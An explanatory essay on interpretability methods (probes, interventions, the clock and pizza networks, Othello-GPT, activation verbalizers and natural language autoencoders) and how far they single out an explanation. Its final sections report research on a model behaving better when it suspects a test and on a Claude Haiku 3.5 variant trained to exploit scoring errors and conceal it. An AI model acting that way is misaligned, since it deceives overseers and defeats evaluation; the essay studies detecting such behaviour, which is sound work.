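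Its behaviour narrows the possibilities a little. Of the 40% who already had the right blood pressure, A works for half and B works for all. So among all patients on the second drug, A must work for at least 20% and B for at least 40%. The other 60% might respond in any way. If all of them would do well on A and none on B, B would be 40 percentage points behind A. If the reverse were true, B would be 80 points ahead. Bellot and colleagues calculate these lower and upper limits.

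If 90% of the patients had already had that blood pressure, and had responded in the same proportions, B would work for at least 90% of everyone on the second drug and A for at most 55%. We could then be sure the system would choose B. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for ruling out a decision in this way. Roughly, the new situation must be similar to enough of what the agent has already dealt with. Observing the agent in several environments can also narrow the limits.

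Some questions remain open whatever we observe. If the agent knows only that something about the patients' blood pressure has changed, we can't rule out any decision. We also can't tell whether the agent believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, because any behaviour is compatible with that belief.

The agent may also be pursuing something other than the outcome we measure. If we know nothing about how the two are related, we can't predict any of its decisions in a new environment. This is a serious problem for a developer who can't tell whether an assistant cares about people's interests or only about approval. If the developer can assume that the two usually go together, they can predict some of its decisions. Suppose that when the medical test shows a patient is healthy, the system's own measure agrees at least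 90% of the time. In the worst case, B is then 64 points behind A, compared with 40 when the measures are the same.

Bellot and colleagues say that their causal models represent an agent's decisions without making any claim about its architecture. Their limits would apply equally to an agent that had no internal model but behaved as though it did.

### Recovering a network's weights

With stronger assumptions still, we can sometimes work out a network's weights from its behaviour. In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann studied networks with one layer of units between input and output, where each unit applies a certain S-shaped function. He proved that if such a network has no redundant units, its outputs for all possible inputs determine its weights, apart from changes that can't affect the outputs, such as renumbering the units. Charles Fefferman later proved a similar result for many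 deeper networks, and in 2020 David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed how to recover many networks whose units turn negative totals into zero. Behaviour can't reveal the scale of the weights around each unit in those networks, because doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's outputs unchanged. All these results depend on knowing what kind of network we are dealing with, much as Moore's depend on a limit on the number of states. They are also of limited help to a network's developers, who already have its weights and still have to find out what those weights do.

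## Does access to a network's internals single out one explanation?

Von Glasersfeld argued that we can never show that a model of another mind matches that mind, because we have no access to the other's thinking. But researchers do have access, in the ordinary sense, to the inside of a neural network. They can read every activation, change any of them, and run the network again from the same starting point, none of which a teacher can do with a child. If lack of access were the only obstacle, researchers should be able to find out which method a network uses and reject every other account of it.

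Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for simple procedures in the weights and activations of trained networks, much as Brown and Burton looked for procedures in children's sums.

### Reading a network and changing it

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model distinguishes favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. They record the model's activations on hundreds of reviews and train the probe to predict from them which reviews are favourable. If the probe is accurate on new reviews, the activations contain information about the reviewer's opinion.

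This evidence is weaker than it seems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made so many comparisons that some were bound to come out positive by chance.

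The paper describes a similar check on probes. The researchers trained probes on the language model BERT and on 100 copies of it with random weights, which had learned nothing. Probes on the real model predicted film reviewers' opinions from their reviews better than chance at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on the random copies. The words of a review are good evidence of the reviewer's opinion, and they leave traces even in an untrained network. When identifying parts of speech, probes on the real model did better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

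Even a probe that passes this check shows only that information is present. The network may not use it, and in that case Dretske would deny that the activations represent anything.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a state by changing that state and observing how the output changes, which is called a causal intervention. Two activations may rise and fall together even though only one of them affects the network's answer. A probe could read the information from either, but changing each one separately can show which one affects the answer.

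Interventions also help researchers find circuits, which are parts of a network that can produce some behaviour without the rest. Researchers disable components to see which ones the behaviour depends on, then try to work out what each of these does.

### The clock and the pizza

If a meeting starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours, it ends at 1. This is addition modulo 12, where the numbers start again after 12. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small network trained on this kind of addition had learned to represent each number as a point on a circle and add the angles, much as a clock does. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight line.

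Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that similar networks can use a different method. These networks also place the numbers on a circle, but then take the point halfway between the two numbers they are adding. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on a twelve-hour clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 3 and 9. Each possible sum has its own line across the circle, so the network can get the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

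*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that a pizza network adds the positions of the two points, whereas a clock network has to multiply them.

Zhong and colleagues trained their networks to add modulo 59. Both kinds got every sum right, so the answers alone could not separate them. But a network chooses its answer by giving every candidate a score, and the two methods predict different scores. For the numbers *a* and *b* and a candidate answer *c*, a single circle contributes

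- clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where *w* depends on how the numbers are spaced around the circle. When *c* is the right answer, the clock's score is always 1. The pizza's score depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are, because two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint near the centre, where all the lines meet.

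One network's scores depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers, and the other's did not. Scores are outputs, so this is still behavioural evidence, like the time a child takes to do a sum. Zhong and colleagues also made two tests that required access to the network's internals. In one, they measured how the score for an answer responds to a small change in the network's internal code for each number. In the pizza method only the average of the two codes matters, so changing either should have the same effect. The two responses were 99.37% alike in the suspected pizza network and 33.36% alike in the suspected clock network.

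The other test was to remove most of the circles from each network, which used several with different spacings. With one circle left, the pizza network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. With three circles it got 91.4% right, so the circles together handled differences that a single circle could not. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

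Several different tests therefore agreed, and a rival account would have to explain all their results. A teacher lacks this kind of evidence when two methods of subtraction always give the same answer. But the tests were designed to distinguish between two known candidate methods. Only about a third of the successful one-layer networks in the study arranged the numbers in circles, and some of those may have combined the two candidates.

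### A dispute about shuffled cards

There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and making one rearrangement and then another has the same effect as some single rearrangement. Mathematicians call a system like this a group. Researchers trained small networks to take two rearrangements and name the single one that has the same effect. Two teams studied these networks and disagreed about how the networks find the answer.

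Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiplies the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it instead sorts rearrangements into sets, such as all those moving a certain card to a certain position, and uses these sets to rule out wrong answers. Stander's team supported their account with causal interventions.

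In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. They found a structure that accounts for both descriptions. With four cards, for example, the network's numbers can correspond to the corners of a tetrahedron, and each rearrangement of the cards rotates or reflects the tetrahedron so that every corner lands where a corner was before.

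They also proposed a stricter test. If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. Their program uses an explanation to construct an idealised network, checks that the idealised network gives the right answers, and calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the scores can't differ by enough to change an answer, the program has proved that the answer is right.

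Wu and colleagues' own explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, and on average the program took about a third as long as trying every input. Their explanation guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, and they found that many of these didn't have the structure they had described. The explanation based on sets guaranteed nothing for any network, though they accept that they may have translated it into a proof too pessimistically.

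They then repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the explanation based on sets could not be true. The results again favoured that explanation. An intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but it supports an explanation only if its result would probably have been different had the explanation been false. Although these interventions might have exposed a bad explanation, passing them did little to confirm that an explanation was correct.

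The two rival accounts turned out to be partial descriptions of the same mechanism, at least in the networks that Wu and colleagues could explain. The researchers settled the dispute by examining how the neurons fitted together and then setting a test that a vague account could not pass, rather than by collecting more evidence of the same kind.

### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

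In these cases, researchers compared a few explanations that someone had thought of. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations they would find if they searched exhaustively. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR. This function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

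Researchers usually look for explanations in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The standard measure of a circuit is its circuit error, the proportion of inputs on which the circuit, running alone, gives a different answer from the whole network. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 with an error of zero. They then looked for ways, consistent with the activations, to read each circuit's neurons as simple logical steps such as "both inputs are 1". They found 45,543 readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

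For example, one neuron in another of their XOR networks takes one of three activation levels, depending on how many inputs are 1.

| Inputs | Both 0 | One is 1 | Both 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | above 0.321 | between −0.003 and 0.321 | below −0.003 |
| Reading with the cutoff at −0.003 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reading with the cutoff at 0.321 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron computes "not both inputs are 1" with the lower cutoff and "neither input is 1" with the higher one. A second neuron has the same pattern, so researchers can assign either role to either neuron, and the later steps of the calculation are consistent with both assignments.

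The other approach is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, and outputs 1 if both are true. Suppose we think a neuron represents "at least one input is 1". We run the network on 0 and 0 and record that neuron's activation. Then we run it on 1 and 0, but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. In the algorithm, this corresponds to making "at least one input is 1" false, so the output should change from 1 to 0.

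Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. XOR has four possible inputs, so each step of the algorithm can be tested with 16 combinations of an original input and a donor input. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms on the original network, but found 159 ways of mapping them onto its neurons that scored a perfect 1. Each algorithm had perfect mappings in several places in the network.

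When the researchers enlarged the networks from two units in each hidden layer to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the approach that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the approach that starts with algorithms. The figures for circuits are underestimates, because in this part of the study the researchers searched only circuits that left out a good part of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one reading of its circuits.

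Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues had expected a reduction because a network learning more tasks has less spare capacity. This gives some hope for language models, which learn a vast number of tasks. But language models are also much larger, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

The researchers couldn't exhaustively search a realistic network, but they did train a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

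A network that learns XOR has only four cases to get right, so it is unusually easy to explain in many ways. The readings also had to describe every neuron as either 0 or 1. The neuron in the table has three levels, and if we describe it as registering how many inputs are 1, we no longer have to choose between the two cutoffs. Some of the 45,543 readings may therefore conflict only because two values are too few to describe the network's neurons. But researchers who study language models also have to describe complicated activations in simple terms, so they may have the same problem.

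### Two paths to the same answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that interventions often fail to single out an explanation because networks contain several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone. Its simplest example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1.

| Test | Network's output | "Only A matters" | "Only B matters" | "Both matter" |
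|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, with A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, with B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If we disable either A or B, the network still works, and the remaining unit looks like the whole mechanism. All three explanations (A alone, B alone, or both) have a circuit error of zero. Preferring the smallest circuit excludes the correct explanation, which includes both units, and leaves a tie between the other two. But if we force each unit to 1 while the input is 0, only the correct explanation still fits.

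This is encouraging, since more kinds of intervention can rule out explanations but never add new ones. But we could choose the right interventions here because we knew there were two pathways. In a large network, pathways may back each other up only in some contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says we don't know in advance which interventions will separate them. Perfect scores for interchange interventions did not separate the explanations of the XOR network.

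### Can we find any algorithm in any network?

To say that a network carries out an algorithm, we need a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a mapping makes the algorithm a correct summary of the network. Roughly, changing a step in the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for interpretability and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

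One step of an algorithm may correspond to a pattern across many neurons, so researchers usually translate the activations into new variables before they make the swaps. In most studies this translation is linear, meaning each new variable is a weighted sum of the activations, but the theory doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if we allow any reversible translation, however complicated, we can map any algorithm for a task onto any network that does the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that every possible output results from some setting of the layer's activations.

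Anderson's recipe for turning mental pictures into descriptions relied on a similar trick. In a network, if the activations still contain everything about the input, a complicated enough translation can compute what the algorithm would do and then select activations that produce the right output. The network then appears to implement the algorithm, even though the translation is computing it.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. In their task, a model reads, for example, that Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, and has to answer "Juana". Using a complicated translation, they mapped an algorithm for this task onto untrained language models with random weights, and got an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Linear translations came close to that score only on fully trained models.

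A perfect score therefore tells us little unless we limit the translation. Requiring it to be linear excludes these absurd results, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, so this limit could also make us miss real mechanisms. They know of no principled way to decide how complicated a translation to allow. A practical safeguard is to try the same kind of translation on random copies of the network. If it succeeds there too, its success with the real network isn't evidence of anything the network has learned.

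Lewis faced the same difficulty with "plus" and "quus", and answered that some meanings are more natural than others. Requiring a linear translation plays a similar role here. It is an assumption about how networks encode things, and the interventions alone can't justify it.

### When are two explanations the same?

If many explanations fit a network, it would help to know which of them really differ. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. They use this definition to ask whether two networks work the same way, without first having to describe how they work.

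One test of whether two networks use the same method starts by making variants of each network. It alters only components that don't affect the behaviour, so each variant should still use the same method as the original. The test then measures how easily a linear translation can turn one network's activations into another's. If the two networks share a method, a variant of the first should be no more similar to the first than to the second by this measure.

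To check this, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list, and the other two count to find duplicates. They built 100 networks for each program, all at least 96% accurate. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, networks based on different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while the similarity between sorting and counting networks was 0.01. Networks that shared a program scored much higher. The method detected a difference in how the networks worked that their answers barely revealed.

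They also applied it to two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, using a task like the one with Juana and Kristi. Earlier researchers had found that the two families solve such tasks with different circuits. The average similarity was at least 0.73 within each family and 0.13 between the families.

This is as close as anyone has come to comparing two minds without first interpreting either, which von Glasersfeld thought impossible. But Sun and Toneva show that the result depends on how much detail an explanation must include. All networks that do the task count as having the same explanation if it only has to specify which outputs go with which inputs, while no two networks share one if it has to include every detail. A useful level of detail lies in between, but someone has to choose it. The method also relies on linear translations and on already knowing which components don't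 matter.

Some explanations may seem to conflict only because they describe a network at different levels. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock and pizza networks carry out the same plan in different ways. Suppose a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder alone fits several numbers, but only 10 fits both. The researchers argue that neurons in both kinds of network provide roughly this type of clue, each favouring a group of possible answers, and that the right answer is where the groups overlap.

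If they are right, a network can be a clock and also follow this general plan, just as two people can both subtract although one borrows and the other counts up. But someone who wants to know which sums a damaged network will get wrong still has to know whether it is a clock or a pizza.

Some rival explanations differ only in their labels. In one explanation that Méloux and colleagues give for an XOR network, one neuron computes "at least one input is 1" and another computes "not both". In a second, the same two neurons compute "neither" and "both". Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on the neurons' outputs turns one explanation into the other, much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But relabelling can't reconcile two explanations that place the same step in different neurons.

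### Are prediction and control enough?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it helps us predict and control the network. This is von Glasersfeld's standard of viability. It is sensible for many purposes, since a developer who can reliably stop a model from giving dangerous advice may not care whether another description would have worked too.

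However, explanations that agree about a network's normal behaviour can imply different ways to change it. If we think that only A matters in the network with two paths, we will disable A to stop the network from outputting 1, but it will still output 1 because of B. Similarly, when researchers disable one component of a language model, other components sometimes compensate. So even a developer who cares only about control has a reason to find out which explanation is right.

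Stricter criteria can rule out more rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of a network's states except those shown to have no causal effect. The proofs used by Wu and colleagues are stricter in another way, because any gap in the explanation weakens the guarantee. Nobody has shown that such criteria would leave only one explanation of a large network. Preferring the simplest explanation is unlikely to be enough, since Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should dismiss a completely different one just because it needs one more neuron.

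It is also unclear whether there is always a single right explanation. Nothing about the XOR network is hidden, and its weights determine exactly what it will do after any intervention. If two explanations predict different results for some intervention, the evidence so far underdetermines the choice, and we can run that intervention to test them. If they predict the same result for every intervention and still conflict, the choice is closer to indeterminate, unless we have a reason to count one of them as the network's real method.

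### From an internal state to a belief

Even when researchers agree about a mechanism, they may not know what it implies about a model's beliefs. Friedman and Duede argued in 2026 that we can't interpret internal findings as being about beliefs without varied tests of behaviour.

Suppose researchers find a state inside a medical model that rises and falls with the probability the model gives for kidney disease. When they raise the state, the model gives a higher probability. The state controls the answer, but it might be a belief about the patient, a tendency to say large numbers, or a tendency to agree with whatever the question suggests. The circuit that connects the state to the answer could look much the same in each case.

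To tell these apart, the researchers would have to check what else changes when they raise the state. If the state is a belief that the patient has kidney disease, raising it should make the model more likely to recommend screening and to bet on the diagnosis, as in Smolin and Wilder's prompts, and less likely to say that the patient's kidneys are healthy. If raising it makes the model more likely to say both that the kidneys are healthy and that the patient has a broken leg, the researchers have probably found a tendency to say yes.

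## Whose concepts appear when a network's activity is put into words?

Anyone who trains a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. Researchers might train one to detect kidney disease because doctors care about it, but a medical model could sort patients in some other way. The researchers might then miss the model's own concept or mistake it for a more familiar one. Something like this happened with a network that Goldstein and Levinstein cite, which was trained on Othello moves.

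### Black and white, or mine and yours?

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. If a new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs against another of the player's own, the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that probes could decode the state of the board from the activations of a network called Othello-GPT.

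Linear probes, which just add up the activations with different weights, were poor at telling whether a square was black, white or empty, but non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, were very good at it. So the network seemed to store the board in a complicated form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled the same boards differently. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then worked almost perfectly.

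| Probe | Accuracy at its best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains why the labels "mine" and "yours" suit the network better than "black" and "white", which is how most people picture the Othello board. The network predicts moves for each player in turn, and the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move.

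A probe that converts "mine" into "black" also has to take account of whose turn it is. A disc is black if either it belongs to the player about to move or White is about to move, but not both. This is the XOR function again, which no weighted sum can compute. The linear probe's 75% is about what it would score by recognising empty squares and guessing the colour of every disc, since discs cover roughly half the board on average during a game. A non-linear probe can do the conversion itself, so the complicated step probably happened in the probe, not in the network.

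Nanda and colleagues also edited the activations to change the owner of a disc, and checked whether the network then predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.72 errors. Simply adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations reduced this to 0.10, while the earlier method, which used the non-linear probes for black and white, reduced it to 0.12. These results therefore give little reason to prefer either set of labels. "Mine" and "yours" have the advantage of simplicity, and they are also supported by the discovery that some components of the network take information only from the current player's earlier moves, and others only from the opponent's.

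Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate either description of the board into the other, so the two don't conflict. But the choice of description affected what researchers found. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network couldn't tell the colours apart.

Even "mine" is a researcher's word. "The same colour as the next disc" would fit the results equally well, and wouldn't suggest that the network has any idea of itself. Nanda and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that linear probes could detect which discs had just changed colour, a concept that neither set of labels includes. From about halfway through a game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it may have other methods that don't need the whole board.

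### Reading activations with another model

A probe can only sort activations by labels that a researcher has already thought of, such as "mine" and "yours". Researchers don't have to choose labels if they use a verbalizer, which is a language model trained or prompted to describe another model's activations in words. But the verbalizer's own concepts and knowledge may end up in its descriptions.

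*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of using a verbalizer. Both insert activations from the target, the model under study, into the verbalizer's processing, together with a question. Patchscopes inserts the activations for a single token and needs no extra training when the verbalizer is a copy of the target. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations, and inserts the activations for every token.

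The questions came from earlier studies and asked for facts about something the target had read about, such as the currency of the United States. Li and colleagues compared both methods with a copy of the same model that was given the question and the original text but no activations. For Llama 3, LIT scored 0.64 on average, Patchscopes 0.38 and the copy 0.64. For Ministral, LIT scored 0.61, Patchscopes 0.27 and the copy 0.68.

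LIT must have used the activations, because nothing else indicated which country the text mentioned. But it may have recovered only the words "United States" from them and supplied the dollar from its own training. Similarly, an interpreter who hears a stranger mention Australia can tell us that its capital is Canberra, but that doesn't show whether the stranger knows it.

Li and colleagues showed that a verbalizer could work this way. They trained a model to reconstruct the target's input text from its activations, then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama 3. When the reconstruction used the activations for every token, this copy answered correctly about as often as LIT did.

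### When the two models know different things

To find out which model the information in a description came from, Li and colleagues needed facts that were in only one model's training data. They invented people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and type of music. Then they trained the target on made-up biographies of these people and interviews with them.

In the original biographies, people's names gave clues to their countries and tastes. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, although its verbalizer had not been trained on the biographies. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, so that the names no longer helped, LIT's score fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, because they were based on the names.

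In a third version, the names and facts were invented, so nobody could guess one from the other. The researchers then varied which model had learned the facts. The table shows the lowest and highest scores across the six kinds of fact.

| Which model had learned the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.15 to 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.47 |
| Only the verbalizer | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.50 |

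The scores were about the same whether or not the target had learned the facts, provided the verbalizer had. A faithful verbalizer would have done well in the first two rows and scored zero in the last, because a target with no information about these people can't encode their favourite foods. Patchscopes has an advantage here because it produces many answers and is marked correct if any of them is right, while LIT gives only one.

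The zeros in the first row are weaker evidence because the target may not have retrieved the facts by the time the researchers recorded its activations, even if it could have stated them when asked. That possibility doesn't help explain the last row, where the verbalizer attributed its own knowledge to a model that lacked it.

It is hard to tell how often an interpreter like Davidson's, trying to understand another person, finds only the beliefs she put there. Li and colleagues could measure this in models because they controlled what each model had learned. They used fairly small models, with 8 billion weights, and mostly question-and-answer tasks, so we can't assume that every verbalizer is this unfaithful. They still think verbalizers are promising, but want researchers to test them in cases where the two models would answer differently.

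### Natural language autoencoders

LIT learns from questions whose answers researchers already know. In May 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method that doesn't need such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target together:

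1. The target reads some text, and the researchers record its activation for one token at one layer. "An activation" here means the whole list of numbers for that token.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives this list in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original list of numbers.
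4. The training procedure measures the error and adjusts both copies to reduce it.

If *h* is the original activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the reconstruction, the procedure tries to minimise the average squared distance between the two lists:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

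To judge the result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the loss with the error they would get by always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

share of variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Suppose an activation consisted of two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reconstructor produced 0.8 and 0.6. Each number is wrong by 0.2, so the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the squared distance averaged 0.08 for the reconstructor and 0.4 for always guessing the average activation, the share of variance explained would be 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.4, or 0.8. Anthropic's autoencoders explained between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variance.

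A copy of Claude that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense about it, so the researchers began with summaries from another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They gave it many pieces of text that broke off partway and asked it to say what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. The verbalizer first learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. After this training alone, the pair explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

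The descriptions began as one model's guesses about what another was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their instructions to Opus are leading and inevitably introduce unknown biases. The style of Opus's summaries, short paragraphs with headings, lasted through the rest of the training, and some of their ways of dividing up a model's thoughts may have lasted too.

### What does a good reconstruction show?

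Wiener's florists could order roses by number because they had identical lists. The verbalizer and the reconstructor can also rely on a shared code. When the reconstruction is good, the description must have contained a lot of information about the activation, at least for a reader with the reconstructor's training. But the two models only need to use words consistently with each other, not in their ordinary sense. If the verbalizer wrote "rabbit" for activations about tax law, and the reconstructor learned to map "rabbit" back to those activations, the reconstruction error would be just as small.

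A low loss is therefore evidence of fit, but it does not require the words to mean to the reconstructor what they mean to us, or even to be readable. In some early experiments without the summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the share of variance explained went up. The later autoencoders write readable English because of how their training started and because the researchers penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far.

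Readable descriptions can also be false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a false claim that the text mentioned the chronicle *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common, though most were related to its subject. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

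A false claim can help the reconstructor if it is on the right subject. For example, naming a Korean chronicle presumably points the reconstructor towards activations about Korean history, whether or not the text mentions the chronicle. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, the reconstruction got worse most when the claim was true. But it also got worse more when a false claim was related to the text than when it was unrelated. These results hold only on average, so a reader can't use the reconstruction loss to decide which claims to believe.

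The researchers also tested whether the two models shared a private code. If "rabbit" had a special meaning for them, or if the order of the paragraphs carried a hidden message, rewriting the description should ruin the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the description, shuffling its points or translating it into French made little difference to the reconstruction. This is good evidence against a code that depends on the exact words, and it makes my example of rabbits and tax law unlikely.

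### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

A stronger test is to change a description and see whether the target's behaviour changes to match. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude normally compares the man's hunger to a starving rabbit's. The verbalizer's description at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits, before Claude had written any of the second.

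Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to Claude's activation at the end of the first line. When this change was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house".

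The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced Claude's activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the model's rhyme didn't change. The same replacement did work on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

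This experiment connects a word in the description to the same word in the poem, which we can read. That link would be hard to explain if "mouse" meant something quite different to the reconstructor. But the edit might just have made Claude more likely to say "mouse", without changing any plan.

Another experiment avoids this problem. Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. When a user asked for an odd number, Claude almost always gave an even one. The researchers then edited the description so that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded, and Claude gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change to its activations. Since the edit only swapped reward for penalty, it probably changed something that Claude uses to choose its answer. However, small changes to the prompt affected which numbers Claude gave, and the experiment didn't seem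 to work on the public version of the model.

### Checking descriptions against other evidence

Some descriptions led the researchers to discoveries they could confirm without the autoencoder. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, long before the reply began. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

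Beliefs are harder to check. Anthropic wants to know when a model suspects it is being tested, since it might then behave better than it would with real users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can't compare the descriptions with the truth "because the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable". Instead, they changed things that should strengthen or weaken the suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed too.

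The descriptions mentioned testing more often in tests than in ordinary use. In 10 of 16 tests, they mentioned it in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10, Claude never mentioned it in its own words. The descriptions tended to mention testing less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. They mentioned it more often when the researchers pushed Claude's activations towards a pattern associated with being tested, and less often when the researchers pushed them away from it.

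Each prediction could have failed, so this is confirmation of the kind the teacher got from 52 − 38. But other explanations would predict much the same results. A transcript of a test often looks like a test, and the verbalizer might recognise the format even if Claude hadn't. Changing the activations directly gives better evidence because it leaves the prompt alone, but it may only make the concept of testing active. As Chalmers points out, an active concept isn't the same as a belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

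In one case, the descriptions could be checked against a known answer, because researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in the system that scores its replies and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent investigating this model found the cause of its behaviour more often when it could read the autoencoder's descriptions, even without access to the training data.

Li and colleagues' question applies here too, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation. It had therefore learned about the same errors and might have mentioned them from its own memory. This hardly matters to an investigator who wants to know what the model has learned, because the copy's memory came from the model. It matters more to one who wants to know what the model's activity represented when it recommended adding chocolate to a recipe.

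### How far does Anthropic trust these tools?

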